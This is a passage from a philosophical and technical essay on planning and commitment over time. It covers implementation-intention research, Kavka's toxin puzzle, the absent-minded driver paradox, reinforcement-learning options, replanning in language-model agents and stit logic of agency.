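- It does not depend on any other traces of the thinking that led to the decision.

Suppose Nadia decides on Wednesday to post a letter when she passes the box at the station. On Friday she sees the box and posts the letter, although she has forgotten the decision. This would meet the conditions. If seeing the box instead reminded her of her reasons, and they persuaded her again, Wednesday's decision would not have produced the act in the way Bergstra requires.

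These conditions make the stored code somewhat like a signed contract, which remains valid even if the signer forgets signing it. They also separate internalized decisions from mental decisions in general. Someone who makes up her mind and loses the thought a minute later has made a mental decision, but not an internalized one, because it left no lasting outcome. The weakness is that nobody can inspect the code, so it is hard to show that an act came from it rather than from a fresh look at the situation.

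In action determination, by contrast, the agent does not produce and store code for later use. Nadia's walk to the new platform is an example, because she had no stored response to a change of platform and determined what to do only when she saw the sign. An onlooker could not always tell the difference, since a traveller who notices the postbox and only then thinks of the letter in her bag would behave just as Nadia did.

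### Experiments on if-then plans

Psychologists have studied a simple kind of self-programming since the 1990s. Peter Gollwitzer distinguished a *goal intention*, such as "I want to do well in the test", from an *implementation intention*, which links a situation to a response, such as "When I sit down at my desk after school, I will open my textbook." According to Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011), people who form implementation intentions let the situation they have specified trigger the act.

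Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer (2005) describe an experiment relevant to Bergstra's unconscious trigger. Some participants made an if-then plan to tell an unfriendly experimenter what they thought of her, while others formed only the goal of doing so. The researchers later showed them her picture subliminally. Participants with an if-then plan then responded faster to negative adjectives and slower to positive ones, while those with only the goal did not. The picture seems to have activated the planned response without their noticing, although the experiment measured reactions to words, not whether anybody confronted her.

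Many more experiments have tested whether such plans change what people achieve. Researchers usually express the result as *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran's 2006 meta-analysis, *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, combined 94 tests, with more than 8,000 participants in total, and found a *d* of 0.65.

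Later estimates are lower. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) combined 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. The table below gives the study's overall figures, taken from The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions*. The last column assumes that results in both groups follow a bell curve.

| Estimate | *d* | Share of the comparison group that the average planner outperforms |
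|---|---|---|
| 2006, 94 tests | 0.65 | 74% |
| 642 tests, all outcomes | 0.36 | 64% |
| 642 tests, behaviour only | 0.27 | 61% |
| 642 tests, all outcomes, after a Bayesian correction for bias | 0.15 | 56% |

Another bias correction reduced the overall figure only to 0.35, so the true size of the effect is uncertain. Sheeran and colleagues found larger effects when the plan had an if-then form, when participants were highly motivated and when they had rehearsed the plan. Rehearsal should help if the plan works by leaving a link in memory.

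Research on particular groups and behaviours also suggests modest effects. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) found an average effect of 0.31 on a similar scale, with large differences between studies. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* (Melum and Martiny-Huenger, 2026) included only plans that linked a perceivable cue to a response the person could perform directly. In 12 randomised comparisons, adults who made such plans reported eating about 0.29 more portions of fruit and vegetables a day than those who did not. All the studies relied on self-reported intake.

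Official records provide firmer evidence. The Behavioral Scientist describes a trial with 287,228 registered Democrats before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary. Callers asked some of them when they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Turnout was 43.8 per cent among people assigned to these calls, many of whom the callers never reached, and 42.9 per cent among people who received no call. In a study of 114 women, 92 per cent of those who planned how to book a cervical screening attended, compared with 69 per cent of the others, and both groups were already highly motivated.

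Voting and screening each happen on a single occasion. *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions* reports an experiment on a repeated activity, exercise, with 877 members of a private gym. Some chose the days and times when they would exercise over the next two weeks, while the others recorded when they had exercised over the previous two. Planning did not increase attendance. The members planned by time rather than by cues such as finishing lunch, so Melum and Martiny-Huenger would probably not count these as strict if-then plans.

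These trials show that a plan can affect behaviour days or weeks later, but they provide little evidence about how. A woman who attended her screening may have responded to a cue without thinking, or she may have remembered her plan and decided to follow it. Errors provide better evidence of how plans work. Bieleke and Legrand (2018), in *More than planned*, asked people to classify objects after forming if-then plans. The plans also made the planned response easier in situations similar to the one specified, which helped when that response was correct and hindered people when a different one was needed.

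However, people can still stop themselves from carrying out an if-then plan. Legrand, Bieleke and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Nothing Will Stop Me?*, found that people who had formed such plans still held back when the planned act became too costly. This fits better with Bratman's idea that people keep their intentions unless they have reason to reconsider than with the idea that a plan works like code that runs regardless once triggered.

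### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983 suggests that even if people can program themselves, they cannot fix every later act that is within their power. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay in the morning, before it is time to drink, and you can keep the money whether or not you drink. Kavka rules out tricks such as hypnosis or paying somebody to force you.

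Suppose the money is worth 100 to you and the illness costs you 5:

| | Drink | Don't drink |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to drink at midnight | 95 | 100 |
| Did not intend to drink | −5 | 0 |

In the afternoon, your payoff is 5 higher if you don't drink, whatever you intended at midnight. You can foresee this at midnight, so you expect not to drink, and it is hard to see how you could then sincerely intend to drink.

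Van Hees and Roy trace the puzzle to a conflict between the requirement that people act as they intend and the requirement that they maximise their payoffs. Standard decision theory attaches payoffs to what people do and what happens to them. In the puzzle, a person is paid for having the intention, whatever they do afterwards, so van Hees and Roy have to extend the theory to represent the case.

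The puzzle is also awkward for the planning theory. Nothing unforeseen happens between midnight and the afternoon, so an agent with stable intentions seems to have no occasion to reconsider, and should drink. David Gauthier accepted this conclusion. If you can't intend to drink while expecting not to, you can't get the outcome at the top right of the table, and a plan worth 95 is better than one worth 0. Bratman disagreed, because someone who keeps a resolution to stop smoking will usually be glad of it later, whereas someone who drinks the toxin will wish she had not. In his view, the reasons for sticking to a plan through temptation don't extend to the toxin.

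On the self-programming account, you could apparently win the money with an if-then plan: "When the clock strikes three, I will drink." But Bergstra allows an agent to deactivate stored code by taking another decision, and you would have good reason to do so at breakfast, once the money was in the bank. If you could foresee this at midnight, you probably would not have stored the code at all. Code that you could not deactivate would resemble hypnosis, which Kavka excluded. Gauthier's answer is possible for someone who really would drink the toxin, but that person has to be ready to drink it for no future benefit. For anyone else, having a good reason to intend to drink is not enough to produce the intention.

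### What holds a long activity together

Building a house, unlike drinking a toxin, takes months. Ferrero (2022), in *Introduction to Part 7*, points out that people can't act directly at a distance in time. However firmly a builder intends in March to finish the roof in August, somebody has to lay the tiles in August. Ferrero distinguishes two ways in which separate steps can make up a long activity.

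In a merely *continuous* activity, the agent takes one step after another without regard to the whole. Ferrero's examples include taking a leisurely walk, following a trail of breadcrumbs and piling up stones. He thinks the extended behaviour of most animals is like this. A bird building a nest responds to what is in front of it, and its steps add up to something useful though the bird has no idea of the whole.

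In a *unified* activity, the agent takes each step because of its place in a structure that she understands and still endorses. A builder, for example, lays the foundations before the walls because she has the finished house in mind. She can do many of the other steps in a different order, but they must all fit together.

Ferrero holds that merely continuous activity can produce a heap or a beehive but not a house. This is doubtful as a claim about products, since a machine could lay bricks by following stored instructions without understanding what a house is. The distinction works better as a claim about why each step occurs, and it then shows what a set of if-then plans may lack. Suppose a builder has stored only rules such as "when the mortar is dry, lay the next row". If the owner moves a window, the builder will follow these rules and lay bricks where the window should now go. A builder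 who understands what the rows are for will leave a gap there, even without a rule about it.

Activities also differ in how they end. Building a house is *telic* because it has an end point at which it succeeds and stops. Walking is *atelic* because a person who is walking has already walked and can stop at any time without having failed. Someone who intends to build a house has therefore settled, at least roughly, when to stop, but someone who intends to go for a stroll has not. She may stop because she makes a further decision, because it starts to rain, or because her usual route has brought her home.

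### Is keeping to a plan a tacit decision?

One objection to Ferrero's account of unified activity is that if the builder takes every step because she still endorses the whole, she seems to be deciding again at every step. The objection applies to simpler plans too. Nadia knows she could turn round and go home at any moment on her way to the station, and she carries on, so it may seem that she is tacitly deciding, all the way there, to keep to her plan. On this view, Monday's decision only influenced a long series of new decisions and never governed Friday's behaviour.

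Planning theorists reply that not reconsidering a plan differs from reconsidering it and deciding to keep it. Bratman thinks that people mostly leave their intentions alone without reflecting on whether to, and that habits largely determine when they reconsider. Ferrero says that one function of plans is to save the agent from deliberating again about what she has already settled. He adds that a plan may sustain an action through the agent's habits and dispositions. If Nadia had to weigh up the concert again at every street corner, her plan would save her no thought. The objector can answer that tacit decisions are quick and take very little effort. But a decision made too quickly to weigh anything is hard to distinguish from simply carrying on.

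These tacit decisions also can't be mental decisions in the usual sense, since Nadia has no uncertainty to resolve as she cycles to the station. She can turn back, and this ability is part of what makes the ride something she does, like the readiness of Frankfurt's driver to brake on the hill, but having an ability she doesn't use is not an act.

O'Brien argues in *The Subjective Authority of Intention* that an old intention still feels binding because of the structure of intention itself. In adopting an intention, a person comes to see herself as open to criticism depending on whether she follows it through. If this is right, Nadia can feel committed on Friday because of what she did on Monday, without having to commit herself again.

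An experiment could also test whether people decide afresh at every moment or follow a stored plan. If they decide afresh, they should notice when the planned act is no longer the best one, but if they follow a stored plan, they will sometimes miss this. Bieleke and Legrand's participants made this mistake when their plans interfered with the response they needed. The objector could reply that the participants tacitly decided on the planned response, and decided badly. But if the objector postulates a tacit decision to match whatever a person does, no experiment could count against it.

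The objection is more convincing about temptation. Suppose Nadia has resolved to drink no wine at a concert, and a friend offers her a glass. According to Ferrero, the philosopher Richard Holton thinks the point of a resolution is to keep her from reopening the question, because she would probably change her mind if she did. Bratman allows that she may reopen it and still refuse, because she recognises that her present preference for wine is temporary. She need not make a new decision to refuse in Holton's way, but if she reconsiders and refuses in Bratman's way, she does make one, and her earlier resolution is only part of the reason she refuses.

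## Is choosing once as good as choosing at every step?

Nadia settled most of her trip to Paris by Wednesday, which saved her from thinking about it on Friday. An agent that could think instantly and without effort would not need to plan ahead for that reason. It could settle everything at the start or pick the best available act at each step. Under certain conditions, both methods lead to the same behaviour.

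### When the two methods agree

At breakfast, the woman who drives to the estate agent's office could adopt the policy "take the car, then the main road if the radio says it is clear and the side road if not". She could also just take the car and choose the road at the junction. Either way she does the same things, and the journey is worth 84.

Richard Bellman, the mathematician who developed this method of working backwards in the 1950s, stated the general rule as the *principle of optimality*. Whatever an agent has done so far, the rest of an optimal policy must be optimal from the situation it has reached. Otherwise the agent could swap the rest for something better, and the original policy would not have been optimal. In a Markov decision process, the best achievable value of a state s is

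V\*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · V\*(s′) ]

An agent that knows V\* behaves optimally if, in each state, it takes any action that achieves this maximum. It can work out these actions beforehand and store them in a table, or work out each one when it enters the state.

This agreement holds only if the agent's goals stay the same and it knows the probabilities. The agent must also be able to tell which state it is in, and the state must include everything about the past that still matters. Thinking must take no time or effort. The policy must also allow a different action for each state that might come up, unlike the buyer's habit of always following the main road.

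Harold Kuhn proved a related result in 1953 about agents who act partly at random. Such an agent can draw a complete plan at random before it starts, which game theorists call a *mixed strategy*, or make a separate random draw at each choice point, which they call a *behavioural strategy*. Kuhn showed that if the agent has *perfect recall*, meaning that it never forgets what it knew or did earlier, every mixed strategy has a behavioural counterpart that gives each outcome the same probability as the mixed strategy does.

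Suppose a walker comes to two forks, and wants to turn left at both on half of his walks and right at both on the other half. He can toss a coin at home to decide both turns. He can also toss it at the first fork and turn the same way at the second, but only if he remembers which way he went. If he forgets and tosses again, a quarter of his walks will go left and then right, and another quarter right and then left.

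Forgetting can also leave an agent who chooses step by step with a worse outcome than he could have planned. Suppose two right turns are worth 2 to a walker, two left turns 1, and any other route 0. If he expects to turn left at the second fork, left is the better choice at the first. If he believes at the second fork that he turned left at the first, left is better there too. He can't gain by changing either turn alone, although a plan to turn right twice would be worth twice as much. With perfect recall, if he had gone right at the first fork, he would know it at the second and go right again. Knowing this in advance, he would see that right is the better first turn.

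### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) made this difficulty much sharper. A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a motorway. If he leaves at the first junction, he reaches a dangerous area, worth 0. If he leaves at the second, he gets home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The junctions look alike, and when he comes to one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

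He can't plan to leave at the second junction, because he won't know when he is there. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by leaving it to chance at each junction. Let p be the probability that he continues. He reaches the motel with probability p² and home with probability p(1 − p), so the plan is worth

1 · p² + 4 · p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p²

This is greatest when 4 − 6p = 0, so p = 2/3 and the plan is worth 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each junction would be worth 1.25. If he chose at random between "always exit" and "always continue" before leaving the bar, he would never get home. In this problem, drawing once in advance is worse than drawing at each step.

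Now he comes to a junction and thinks again. Over 300 trips with p = 2/3, he would arrive at the first junction 300 times and at the second 200 times. It therefore seems reasonable for him to give a probability of 300/500, or 0.6, to being at the first. Call this probability α. If he now continues with some new probability p at this junction and any later one, he expects

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(p + 4(1 − p))

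which is greatest at p = (7α − 3)/6α. With α = 0.6, that is 1/3. By this calculation, keeping to 2/3 is worth 1.6 and switching to 1/3 is worth 1.8. He has learned nothing new, since he knew in the bar that he would come to a junction, and he wants the same things as before. Yet he seems to have a reason to drop his plan.

The switch would hurt him. The odds of 0.6 to 0.4 hold only if he continues two times in three, and switching would change that to one time in three. He also can't switch at the second junction only, because he would have reasoned the same way at the first and switched there too. A driver who used 1/3 at both junctions would average 4/3 − 3/9 = 1 per trip, which is no better than always going to the motel.

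Piccione and Rubinstein also looked for a probability that a driver who reasons this way would not want to revise. The only one is a 4/9 chance of continuing, which means a 5/9 chance of exiting. A driver who uses it gets an average payoff of about 1.19, less than the 1.33 he could have had by planning in advance and keeping to the plan.

### The reply from Aumann, Hart and Perry

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, denied that there is any paradox. In their view, the driver at a junction controls only what he does at that junction. He should hold his behaviour at the other one fixed at 2/3 and ask what to do here:

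- If he exits, he gets 0 if this is the first junction and 4 if it is the second, so he expects 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.
- If he continues and this is the first junction, he will later exit with probability 1/3 and continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3 + 2/3 = 2. If this is the second, he gets 1. He expects 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

The two are equal, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. More generally, the LessWrong post *Absentminded driver* derives that if he continues with probability q at the other junction, raising p here changes his expected payoff at the rate of (4 − 6q)/(1 + q). If q is below 2/3, he should continue with probability 1, and if it is above 2/3, he should exit with probability 1. Only at 2/3 can he use the same probability at both junctions without wanting to change it at either.

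This reply identifies the mistake in the driver's calculation, but since exiting and continuing are equally good, the calculation at the junction still gives him no reason to use 2/3 instead of, say, 1/2. He has to remember the plan or work it out again. The equality also depends on how he forms his beliefs about which junction he is at. Piccione and Rubinstein describe another reasonable way, in which he divides the probability of each whole trip equally among the junctions it includes. He would then assign a probability of 2/3 to being at the first junction, and continuing would be worth about 1.67, compared with 1.33 for exiting.

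The reply also fails if the driver can't act at random. His best plan is then always to continue. But if he is sure to continue at the other junction, he is equally likely to be at the first or the second, so exiting has an expected value of 2 and continuing a value of 1. Piccione and Rubinstein, answering critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), insist that the puzzle is strongest in this case. They also ask what "mysterious psychic process" would lead a driver to treat a change of mind now as no evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances later.

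Wei Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* recommends a simpler procedure, in which the driver recalls or recomputes the best plan at each junction and carries it out without asking where he is. Piccione and Rubinstein agree that he ought to follow the plan made in the bar, but they find it puzzling that maximising expected payoff at the junction can mean departing from it.

Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, reject 2/3. They argue that on seeing a junction the driver does learn something, namely that he has not already left the motorway. By updating on this they arrive at a probability of about 0.53 for continuing, and they argue that only this answer protects him from a series of bets on which he is sure to lose. A comment under Dai's post derives the same number and rejects it as a guide to action, because the average behind it counts every trip past the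 first junction twice although the driver is paid once. For a driver who cares about how his trips turn out, that objection seems right:

| How he settles the probability of continuing | Probability | Average value of a trip |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan in the bar | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Milano and Perea's updating | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| The one probability that on-the-road reasoning leaves alone | 4/9 | 1.19 |
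| A single revision on the road, used at both junctions | 1/3 | 1.00 |

The puzzle also depends on Piccione and Rubinstein's rule that the driver may not use any external aid to memory. If he could put a coin in the ashtray at the first junction, he would see it at the second and exit there, and every trip would be worth 4.

### One agent or a series of agents

Piccione and Rubinstein trace the disagreement to an ambiguity in the model. A choice point can be a place where the agent decides or a place where it carries out an earlier decision. If the agent has perfect recall, the distinction makes no difference to what it does when it acts optimally, so theorists could ignore it. But for the driver, the distinction determines which calculation he should make.

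In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Itzhak Gilboa argues that theorists should remove the ambiguity by never putting two moments on the same path into one information set, the group of moments that an agent can't tell apart. He treats the driver as two agents, equally likely to act first, each of whom takes the other's behaviour as given. If both must behave alike, each continues with probability 2/3. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) formalizes this version and proves that it has perfect recall.

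The two agents can also take different roles, which the driver's earlier and later selves can't. If one agent always exits and the other always continues, they get home whenever the one who continues acts first, so their expected payoff is 2. Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that anybody would think of himself as two people in this way, but the description can be literally true of an organisation. They mention an older interpretation by John Isbell, in which many employees with the same interests act at different times on the same simple instructions. A company that can't tell its staff who will act first can still choose the instruction that works best when everyone follows it.

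*You Only Get One Shot* recommends dividing every agent in this way, at least as an exercise. Its basic unit is the "actor-moment", which gets one chance to act and then becomes part of history. The usual view is that an agent persists while it observes, acts and updates its memory. On the one-shot view, updating a memory is one of several ways an actor-moment can affect later ones, along with writing a note, forming a habit and training a replacement. The essay accepts that the usual view is approximately right for people and animals, because they hold together over time.

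The one-shot view explains why planning and choosing step by step can give different answers. A plan works only if the later actor-moments inherit it and act on it, and the driver's later self inherits no information about the first junction. This does not imply that each actor-moment makes a decision. The essay leaves open how long a "moment" is, so the number of actor-moments depends on the modeller, as the number of time steps does.

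Choosing well at each moment also does not guarantee a good result overall. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (Conitzer, 2017) describes a game in which a forgetful player wakes three times. She makes the best choice at each waking, given what she does at the others, and still ends up worse off than she could have been. The game involves no chance events, so this result does not depend on disputed probabilities. According to *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), every game of this kind has at least one set of strategies from which no player would gain by changing what they do at a single point. Such strategies may be far from the best plan, as the walker's two left turns illustrate.

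### Choosing twenty times in a thousand steps

An agent can also choose occasionally, instead of settling everything at the start or choosing at every step. Sutton and colleagues formalize this with "options", each of which has its own starting states, policy and stopping rule. For example, a robot's option for docking with its charger can start only when the charger is in view, and ends when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger.

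Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps and every option has a 2 per cent chance of ending after each step. Options then last 50 steps on average, so the agent selects one about 20 times. It performs 1,000 actions, but nearly all of them follow from the policy of an option it has already selected. After each step it also has to notice whether the option has ended, as a driver notices that she hasn't reached her turning yet.

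Fewer choice points make planning easier. Sutton and colleagues simulated a grid of four rooms in which an agent had to reach a particular doorway. They computed each cell's value by working backwards from the goal in repeated rounds. With single moves, two rounds gave correct values only to cells within two moves of the goal. With options for walking to a doorway, two rounds were enough to find the best route from every cell.

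The drawback is that the agent can do only what its options allow. In another simulation, an agent crossed an open space using options that each led straight to one of seven landmarks. Its best route from landmark to landmark took 600 steps, while the best possible route took 425.

Much of this loss disappears if the agent can abandon an option partway. Let Q(s, o) be the value of continuing with option o in state s, and V(s) the value of selecting afresh there. Sutton and colleagues proved that if the agent stops whenever Q(s, o) is less than V(s), its new behaviour is worth at least as much as the old from every state, and strictly more from any state where an interruption might follow. If the agent interrupts once and then returns to its old behaviour, it has replaced the rest of an option with something worth more. Repeating this replacement never lowers the value. In the landmark simulation,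 interrupting let the agent take a shorter path and finish in 474 steps.

This seems to favour reconsidering at every step, but the theorem assumes that the values are correct and that comparing them takes no time. The second assumption was reasonable in the simulation, because the agent had already computed the values while planning and only had to look them up. Interruption shortened the journey by 126 steps, to 474. If each comparison had delayed the agent by more than about 0.27 of a step, the shorter route would have taken longer than the original one.

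### When reconsidering has a cost

People and robots often have to recalculate the values, and the world may change while they do. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) studied this problem using simulated agents on a grid where holes appeared and vanished. An agent scored by reaching a hole before it vanished. "Bold" agents finished their current plan before reconsidering, while "cautious" ones reconsidered at every opportunity. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agents' speed.

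The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent time re-examining plans that were still sound. When it changed quickly, the cautious agents did better because they gave up on holes that had vanished and noticed new ones nearby, while the bold agents kept walking towards the vanished ones.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the ranking can reverse. Suppose each hole is ten steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and planning takes half a unit. A bold agent, which plans once per hole, needs 10.5 units to reach a hole, while a cautious agent, which plans before every step, needs 15. If no holes vanish, the bold agent reaches about 95 holes in 1,000 units and the cautious one about 67. Now suppose three in four holes vanish when the agent is halfway there. The bold agent still walks the full distance to each one and reaches about 24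 holes before they vanish. The cautious agent turns away from each vanished hole after 7.5 units and reaches about 27.

These simulations support Bratman's claim that stable intentions help agents with limited time, but only where the world is stable enough. An ideal agent would reconsider exactly when doing so would change its plan. A real agent usually can't know this without reconsidering, so it needs a sign that is easy to check, such as the disappearance of the hole it was heading for.

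Researchers have recently returned to the question with agents built on large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. A common method has the model reason in words before every action. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, compared this with planning every two, four, eight or more steps and with never planning. They tested agents in a survival game called Crafter and in a search through a network where the agent could see only the nearest part. In both, planning at some intermediate rate worked better than planning at every step or not at all.

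The paper weighs the expected gain from a new plan against the computation, delay, and instability that replanning brings. Both games waited for the agent to move, so delay did no harm, but constant replanning still lowered the scores. The paper attributes this to agents retracing their steps and wavering between goals when they replan too often. This goes beyond Kinny and Georgeff's finding, since reconsidering can do harm even in a world that waits for the agent, if the agent's judgments of its plans are unreliable. It also shows why the theorem on interruption needs correct values. An agent with noisy estimates of two equally good routes may keep turning back.

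According to Paglieri and colleagues, instability does less harm when plans are better. The best planning rate for the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models they tested may therefore be too low for the much stronger models of late 2026. Measuring this requires care because an agent may announce a plan and not follow it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) points out that an agent can also complete a task by chance or from memory, so success alone does not show that it followed its plan.

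Paglieri and colleagues also trained the smaller model to decide for itself when to plan. It first imitated 1,024 games in which a larger model had planned every 2 to 12 steps, then learned by trial and error, with a penalty for long plans. The trained agents followed their plans, replanned when necessary and learned from fewer games than agents trained without plans. With plans written by people, they could collect diamonds, which they did not manage on their own.

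In the mathematical description of this agent, a variable d is 1 at each step where the agent makes a new plan and 0 where it keeps the old one. Formally, then, the agent decides at every step whether to plan. But the program has no separate part that makes this decision. The model produces text, and d is 1 if the text begins with a plan. If the agent keeps its old plan for ten steps, d is 0 at each of them because the agent wrote no new plan, and the zeros aren't evidence that it considered writing one.

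## Can a logic built on choices describe continuous action?

Decision trees and Markov decision processes help work out what an agent should do. Logicians use similar trees to state what it means for an agent to have made something true. The best-known theory that does this is *stit* theory, short for "sees to it that". Roughly, an agent sees to something when what she does at a moment of choice guarantees it. This works well for flicking a switch or signing a contract, but less well for somebody who is halfway home and has nothing to choose for the next hundred metres.

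*Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency* (Belnap 1991) traces stit theory back to Anselm of Canterbury, who wrote around 1100 that to do anything is to make something so or not so. Nuel Belnap, one of the theory's founders, attaches "sees to it that" to whole sentences instead of treating actions as events, partly because sentences, unlike events, have negations. If Jones refrained from buttering the toast, there was no buttering for a theory of events to describe.

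### Moments, histories and choice cells

Stit theory models time as a tree. Its points are *moments*, each with a single past but possibly several futures. A *history* is one complete path through the tree, representing one way everything could go. H(m) is the set of histories that pass through moment m.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009) points out that an agent usually can't select a single future but can rule some out. The theory therefore divides H(m) into non-overlapping groups called *choice cells*, each representing something the agent can do at m. Histories that separate only after m must be in the same cell, because nobody can choose at m between futures that have not yet divided.

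Suppose that Ruth is at the door of her office at five o'clock, with an umbrella beside her, and that four histories are open:

| History | What Ruth does | Weather | Does she get home dry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | Takes the umbrella | Rain | Yes |
| h₂ | Takes the umbrella | No rain | Yes |
| h₃ | Leaves it | Rain | No |
| h₄ | Leaves it | No rain | Yes |

Her cells are {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄}. She can choose between the cells, but the weather determines which history in the chosen cell occurs. Sentences about the future are true or false only relative to a moment and a history. At five o'clock, "Ruth will get home dry" is true on h₁ and false on h₃.

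The basic operator is called the *Chellas stit*, after the logician Brian Chellas. At moment m on history h, an agent sees to it that φ if and only if

φ is true at m on every history in the cell that contains h.

The *deliberative* operator, which *The deliberative stit* (1995) examines in detail, adds a second condition:

φ is false at m on at least one history in H(m).

On h₁, Ruth sees to it in both senses that she will get home dry, because she gets home dry on both histories in her cell but not on h₃. On h₄ she gets home dry only by luck, because her cell there also includes h₃. "The sun will set this evening" is true on all four histories, so she sees to it in the basic sense but not in the deliberative one.

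The second condition means that an agent doesn't necessarily see to everything that follows from what she sees to. In Belnap's example, someone who sees to it that an injured man is bandaged has not thereby seen to it that anyone is injured.

### When there is nothing to choose

A minute later, Ruth is in the street with her umbrella, and it may or may not rain. Only h₁ and h₂ are left, and suppose that nothing she can do at this moment would separate them. She then has a single cell, which stit theorists call a *vacuous* choice. The same sentence now gets a different result:

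| "Ruth sees to it that she will get home dry", on h₁ | At the door | In the street |
|---|---|---|
| Her cells | {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄} | {h₁, h₂} |
| Basic sense | True | True |
| Deliberative sense | True | False, because she gets home dry on every open history |

With one cell, the first condition requires φ to be true on every history through the moment, and the second requires it to be false on one of them, so no sentence can meet both. In the deliberative sense, then, an agent with a vacuous choice sees to nothing at that moment, and she can't refrain from anything either. Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 9*, a set of course notes, illustrates this with a moment that has only one history, at which the agent fails to see to something but does not refrain from it. In the basic sense, an agent with a vacuous choice sees to whatever is already inevitable, including the sunset.

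Belnap thinks that most of us may be in this position most of the time, and that we certainly are when asleep. Stit theory therefore does not imply that agents choose at every moment. Its cells also differ from the options an agent considers. In *On the Formal Structure of Continuous Action*, Müller (2005) takes them to be given by nature, so Ruth has them whether or not she has noticed them. Like Helen Steward, he assumes that agency requires a really open future. Two cells at a moment mean that Ruth could do either of two things, not that she was unsure or made a mental decision.

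A modeller has to decide how to draw the cells, and habits make this difficult. If the cells represent what an agent is able to do, the house buyer who always follows the main road has two at the junction. If the modeller treats her habit as a fixed part of the world, she has only one cell, and in the deliberative sense she sees to nothing there. The definitions of the operators don't determine which model is right.

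An agent can also get credit now for an earlier choice. *In the realm of agents* (Belnap and Perloff 1993) uses an operator that other writers call the *achievement* stit. It applies if an earlier choice guaranteed that Q would be true by now, and if Q might still have turned out false by now at the moment of that choice, which is called the *witness*. At six o'clock on h₁, Ruth is at home and dry, and the witness is the moment at the office door. She has seen to it that she is dry even if she has had no choice since five.

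### What a group can guarantee

Stit theorists work out what a group can do by intersecting its members' cells. A history remains open after the group's choice only if it is in every cell the members chose. Belnap and Perloff borrow a picture from von Neumann, in which one agent picks the row of a grid and another picks the column. If the grid has three rows and four columns, the pair has twelve combined choices.

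In an example from the Bochum notes, a student can study or slack, and a professor can prepare the course or do research. The entries show whether a great seminar is certain:

| | Student studies | Student slacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Professor prepares** | Certain | Not certain |
| **Professor does research** | Not certain | Not certain |

The professor's choice to prepare restricts the future to the top row, and the student's choice to study restricts it to the left column. Both the row and the column include histories with a poor seminar. The top left cell, where they overlap, is the only one in which every history has a great seminar. The pair therefore sees to it that the seminar is great, though neither of them does so alone. A joint choice need not settle everything. In a small example from *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013), one agent's choice leaves three possibilities,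 and the pair's choice still leaves two.

These definitions don't require the members to share an intention or even to know about each other. They also include bystanders, because if a group guarantees something, so does any larger group that includes it. In Belnap and Perloff's example from *The Three Musketeers*, four friends scrape together nine or ten pistoles. If three of them could have guaranteed the money without d'Artagnan, the four still count as having seen to it. Belnap and Perloff therefore define *strict* joint agency, which requires that no smaller part of the group guarantees the result.

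Stit theorists also assume *independence of agents*, that every combination of simultaneous choices is possible, so no cell in the grid is empty. If Tim has a choice that guarantees he dances with Tom, then Tom can't have a choice at the same moment that guarantees they don't dance.

Independence implies that one agent can never see to it that another sees to something. Suppose that the professor, by preparing, could guarantee that the student sees to it that her essay gets finished. Because of independence, the student can choose either column while the professor prepares, so she would have to see to the essay in both columns. The essay would then get finished on every history, which makes it inevitable, and in the deliberative sense an agent can't see to something inevitable.

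People do say such things, however. In the novel, Queen Anne sees to it that d'Artagnan retrieves her diamonds. Belnap and Perloff reply that she sees to it only that he is *obliged* to retrieve them, and he does the rest. This resembles Bergstra's distinction between a decision's outcome and its effect. They add that an agent may instead force a choice on somebody, as Cardinal Richelieu does when he makes a man choose between spying on his own wife and going back to his cell.

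### Actions that are still under way

All these operators describe an agent who has guaranteed a result. Müller contrasts Davidson's examples of finished actions, such as "Jones buttered the toast", with those in Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention*, which are mostly of actions in progress, such as "She is making tea". Unlike a report of a finished action, a report of an action in progress can be true even if the action never succeeds. Carlos may be building a house even if he later gives up and no house ever exists. Linguists call this the *imperfective paradox*.

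The operators can't represent Carlos's case because, with each of them, if an agent sees to it that φ, then φ is true. So if Carlos was seeing to it that there would be a house, there will be a house.

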